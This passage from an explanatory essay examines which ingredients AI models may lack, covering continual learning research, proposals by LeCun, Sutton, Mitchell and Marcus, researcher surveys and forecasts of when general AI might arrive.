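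By early December 2026 there was little public sign that Douglas had been right. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reports the view of a start-up's founders that companies still have to guide models repeatedly, like new employees. The founders sell a remedy, so they have a reason to stress the problem. However, one of them, the Cambridge professor Mark Girolami, attributes it mainly to how people design and deploy AI systems and not necessarily to their basic architecture. Another start-up, Trajectory, which investors valued at 300 million dollars according to Inc. Russia, offers to retrain freely available models automatically on feedback from their users. This is closer to learning on the job, but it works by running ordinary training more often.

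Research in the autumn made progress on parts of the problem. A team at Georgia Tech built a method, Synapse, in which one language model writes news articles and practice questions about new events and another trains on them. The team tested it on invented events set between 2030 and 2035, so that no model could already know the answers. According to Inc. Russia, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions correctly after training with Synapse, compared with 54% under an existing method. Synapse sometimes did worse than an ordinary search on exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed. It also adds facts rather than the skills Patel's complaint is about.

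Google researchers proposed that a model should alternate between waking and sleeping, according to DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*. While awake, the model keeps new information in a temporary store. During sleep it takes no new input, moves this information into newly added modules so that the old connections stay intact, and practises on examples it makes up. This arrangement resembles the division of labour between the brain's hippocampus and neocortex.

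A third line of work lets a model edit its own connections. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere with a model of 27 billion parameters. In its best session, the model raised its score on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It withdrew its changes in five of the eight sessions. Continual learning requires gains to accumulate, but here they did not, because each session began from the original model.

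Whether the prediction failed depends on what counts as satisfying it. Some people never expected the network itself to change. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in his newsletter in 2025 that larger systems with more context would become indistinguishable from human learners. *When Memories Get Good* expects better use of saved notes to make this kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027, though it reports that the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up irrelevant notes. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, wrote in February 2026 that coding agents had begun to look through his old projects and recall a problem from two months before.

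Keeping notes didn't make leading models any better at the board game in Epoch AI's experiment, though a programmer with such an agent may feel that the problem is mostly solved. It is easier to write down that a dataset needs an extra step than how to play a game well. Laboratories may have made more progress than they have announced, so the public record can show only that no company has convincingly demonstrated a solution. Amodei's estimate still has more than a year left.

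### Learning by watching and acting

Yann LeCun, who helped to develop the networks that first read bank cheques, has long doubted that text alone can produce human intelligence. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) describe what they would build instead. Their criticism is broader than Patel's. They argue that today's AI models learn only because engineers collect their data, choose their tasks and decide when each stage of training ends, and that the models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed.

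They divide learning into two systems. System A learns by observation. A six-month-old baby can tell monkeys' faces apart as well as people's, but by nine months it has specialised in human faces, simply from what it sees. Predicting the next word in a text is learning of this kind. System B learns by acting, as a child learns to walk, through rolling, crawling and falling over. Reinforcement learning belongs here. The learner looks for the way of acting that makes this as large as possible, on average:

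J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

Each system is weak where the other is strong. System A can use enormous amounts of data, but it can't choose what to look at next and can't easily tell causes from coincidences by watching alone. System B finds out what causes what, but it needs many attempts and a well-defined r, which nobody can write down for a child's summer plans. If System A first learns a simple description of the world, System B has fewer possibilities to try. In one experiment they cite, a program that had learned to summarise the screen in this way played Atari games as well as one that received the game's state directly.

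Their third part, System M, is a controller that decides when to watch, when to act and which data to learn from. A toddler with a new toy may poke at it, copy another child or follow a parent's instructions, without anyone scheduling this. For AI models, engineers currently make these choices by hand. Dupoux and colleagues would develop System M through a process modelled on evolution, which adjusts the controller and the other systems' starting points so that they learn well later.

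On this account, low points appear wherever the world differs from the training data, and more data can't remove them all, because real life always contains new cases and keeps changing. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar ARC games as it played, so the claim that deployed models learn nothing is too strong if it includes learning within a session. But the model kept none of that skill for the next user, so the claim still holds across sessions. The proposal is a research plan, so it offers no evidence yet that such a system would have fewer low points.

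Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further and regards learning from experience as the whole point. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. They argue that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learns is only an approximation and needs constant updating. They therefore call training on artificial data "a big mistake".

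Sutton also claims that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation. The best-known evidence for that algorithm, which he and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, is about the ability to learn new tasks. Networks trained on thousands of small image tasks in a row gradually lost this ability, but resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals kept them learning. This result doesn't show that the algorithm cures forgetting, because a network that can always learn something new may still forget what it knew.

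### A body, drives and explicit rules

Other proposals concern what a system is or knows more than how it learns. Mitchell argues that most AI researchers, encouraged by the success of models trained on language, have treated embodiment, drives and engagement with the world as irrelevant to intelligence. She infers from the models' bizarre errors that any internal picture of the world they have isn't like ours. The inference is reasonable, but a model could represent the world in an unfamiliar way and still represent it well, and odd errors don't show that having a body would correct them.

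Mitchell's proposal fits the car question, since anyone who has driven to a car wash knows that the car has to be there. It fits less well with errors in abstract work, such as those in a 182-page economics paper. Patel's December 2025 essay also offers an argument against treating the body as the main obstacle. With very little practice, people can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely, so the robots' arms and cameras are already good enough. But the operators learned about objects through their own bodies, so Mitchell could answer that they supply the missing experience.

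Drives may also matter because a person who cares whether an answer is right has a reason to check it. Many of the research agents' failures look like a lack of this concern, since the agents stopped early with money and time left. But reinforcement learning could reward checking, and an agent trained that way might behave as if it cared.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to bring back part of symbolic AI. In the late 1990s he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it still tended to put 0 at the end. A person would have seen that the rule was to copy the input. Marcus concluded that networks of this kind learn about particular examples but not rules that hold for any value, and he has since argued for combining networks with explicit rules and facts. In 2023 he and Douglas Lenat proposed that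 language models could learn from Cyc, a collection of common-sense statements that Lenat's team had been writing by hand since 1984.

His experiment anticipated more recent work, such as the experiment in which a network could not recognize a finished 15 puzzle because no training text began with one. But a small transformer learned the clock arithmetic exactly, without built-in rules. Explicit facts also would not obviously help with trick questions like the one about the car, because Wu and colleagues found that models often already have the relevant fact. And even after decades of work on Cyc, people still know far more than anyone has written down, as Bar-Hillel predicted.

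Explicit rules have nevertheless returned, because models now write and run programs, which are sets of exact rules. Marcus counts this as support for his view. Writing programs helps when a person or the model can turn a problem into code, but it does little for a question about taste.

### What surveys of researchers show

The most widely quoted survey appears in a March 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. The panel asked researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence. Of 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

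This is good evidence that doubt is common outside the companies that build the largest models, but it does little to support any particular missing ingredient. People would choose "unlikely" whether they think the field needs a completely new kind of machine or expect a modest addition, such as better memory, to be enough. Researchers could also disagree about whether the systems of late 2026 are scaled-up versions of the "current approaches" that existed when the panel did its work, because training models to reason at length was only just becoming standard then. Respondents chose to take part. Academics rarely get to see the largest models before release, but they have a smaller financial stake in the answer than the heads of AI companies.

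A much smaller survey in 2026 asked roughly ten AI safety researchers about continual learning. Five of the seven who answered put the chance of seeing it in wide use within three years below 50%. Four of six thought it more likely than not that the first AI able to do most people's jobs would have it. On each forecasting question, the highest and lowest answers differed by 70 percentage points. One respondent would have raised an estimate from 40% to 65% if the question had been about working prototypes, so part of the spread comes from how respondents interpreted the questions. The sample is too small to show what the field as a whole thinks.

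### One deficit or several

Some of the proposals may describe the same shortfall. When a user corrects a model during a conversation, the model adapts after a few examples but soon loses what it learned. Retraining has lasting effects but needs far more examples. People learn from a few examples and retain what they learn. Sutskever stresses learning from few examples, Patel stresses retention, and Sutton wants both, as do Dupoux and colleagues. A new method that gave models both abilities would provide much of what they all ask for.

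Mitchell's and Marcus's proposals can't be reduced to this, because a system could learn quickly and remember everything without having a body or storing explicit rules. The proposals also differ in which weaknesses they would explain.

| Proposed ingredient | Advocate | Low points it would explain | Low points it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better generalization | Sutskever | Failures on new or reworded problems | Hardly any |
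| Continual learning | Patel | Lost preferences and repeated mistakes in long jobs | Slips on a single question |
| Observation and action under a controller | Dupoux, LeCun and Malik | Failures where conditions differ from training | Slips on familiar material |
| Constant learning from experience | Sutton | Failures in a changing world | Slips on familiar material |
| A body and drives | Mitchell | Physical common sense, unchecked answers | Errors in abstract work |
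| Explicit rules and facts | Marcus | Rules applied inconsistently | Poor taste and judgment |

Sutskever's proposal, poor generalization, seems to do best in the table, but mainly because it is the vaguest. Nearly any mistake can count as a failure to generalize, which makes the proposal hard to refute. The proposal that models lack continual learning is much more specific. If a model gained continual learning and kept making the same isolated mistakes, they must have had another cause.

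The experts agree more about the symptoms than about the cause. Even Amodei accepts that models need far more data than people do. But a majority belief that something is missing doesn't show majority support for any one ingredient, because many of these researchers would reject each other's candidates. Dreyfus named three human abilities in 1965, and the later advances didn't come from building those three.

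The abilities that experts name as missing can change, as Karpathy's list shows. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence was still about a decade away, and the deficits he named included continual learning and computer use. Five months later OpenAI reported a score above the human average on OSWorld, a test of computer use. The test is too narrow to show that models no longer lack this ability, but computer use has clearly improved faster than continual learning.

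### What follows for timing

Not everyone who thinks an ingredient is missing expects slow progress. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does. He thought that if progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of office jobs would disappear. But he expected a sudden jump in the value of AI once somebody solved continual learning, because thousands of copies could learn different jobs and pool what they learned, which people can't do. Greenblatt cautioned that the jump would be slower if continual learning took a lot of computation. Sutskever estimated that a system that learns as well as people was five to twenty years away.

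Amodei thinks the missing ingredient matters less. He thought that broad training and learning inside a long prompt might be enough for his "country of geniuses in a data center", and that most of the economic effect could come without continual learning. In February 2026 he was 90% confident of reaching that level within ten years and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take one to three years. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that Anthropic officially told the US government in March 2025 to expect such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, and gives reasons for doubt. Anthropic's standard was matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, which the best models of late 2026 don't seem to meet because their research judgment is weak.

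Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who replied to Patel's essay, agreed that continual learning was missing but gave even odds that it would arrive by the end of 2028. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer without it and then help people speed up AI research, so that an invention that would otherwise have come in 2032 would come within months.

Toner cites the hope that automated research will fix AI's weaknesses as an example of assuming that unevenness will go away, though she doesn't claim that it is wrong. She argues that AI can be highly disruptive in the short run while remaining bad at important things, so lasting weaknesses don't mean the next decade will be quiet. The order in which abilities arrive will affect who gains or loses power, and those people will influence what developers build next.

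Her argument also applies to research, which combines work that software can check with decisions about what is worth trying. OpenAI's agents, for example, succeeded on their own far more often at monitoring training runs than at writing code to run finished models. If that gap persists, automation will speed up some parts of research far more than others. Kokotajlo's forecast depends on whether the parts that speed up less include the search for a way to make models keep learning.
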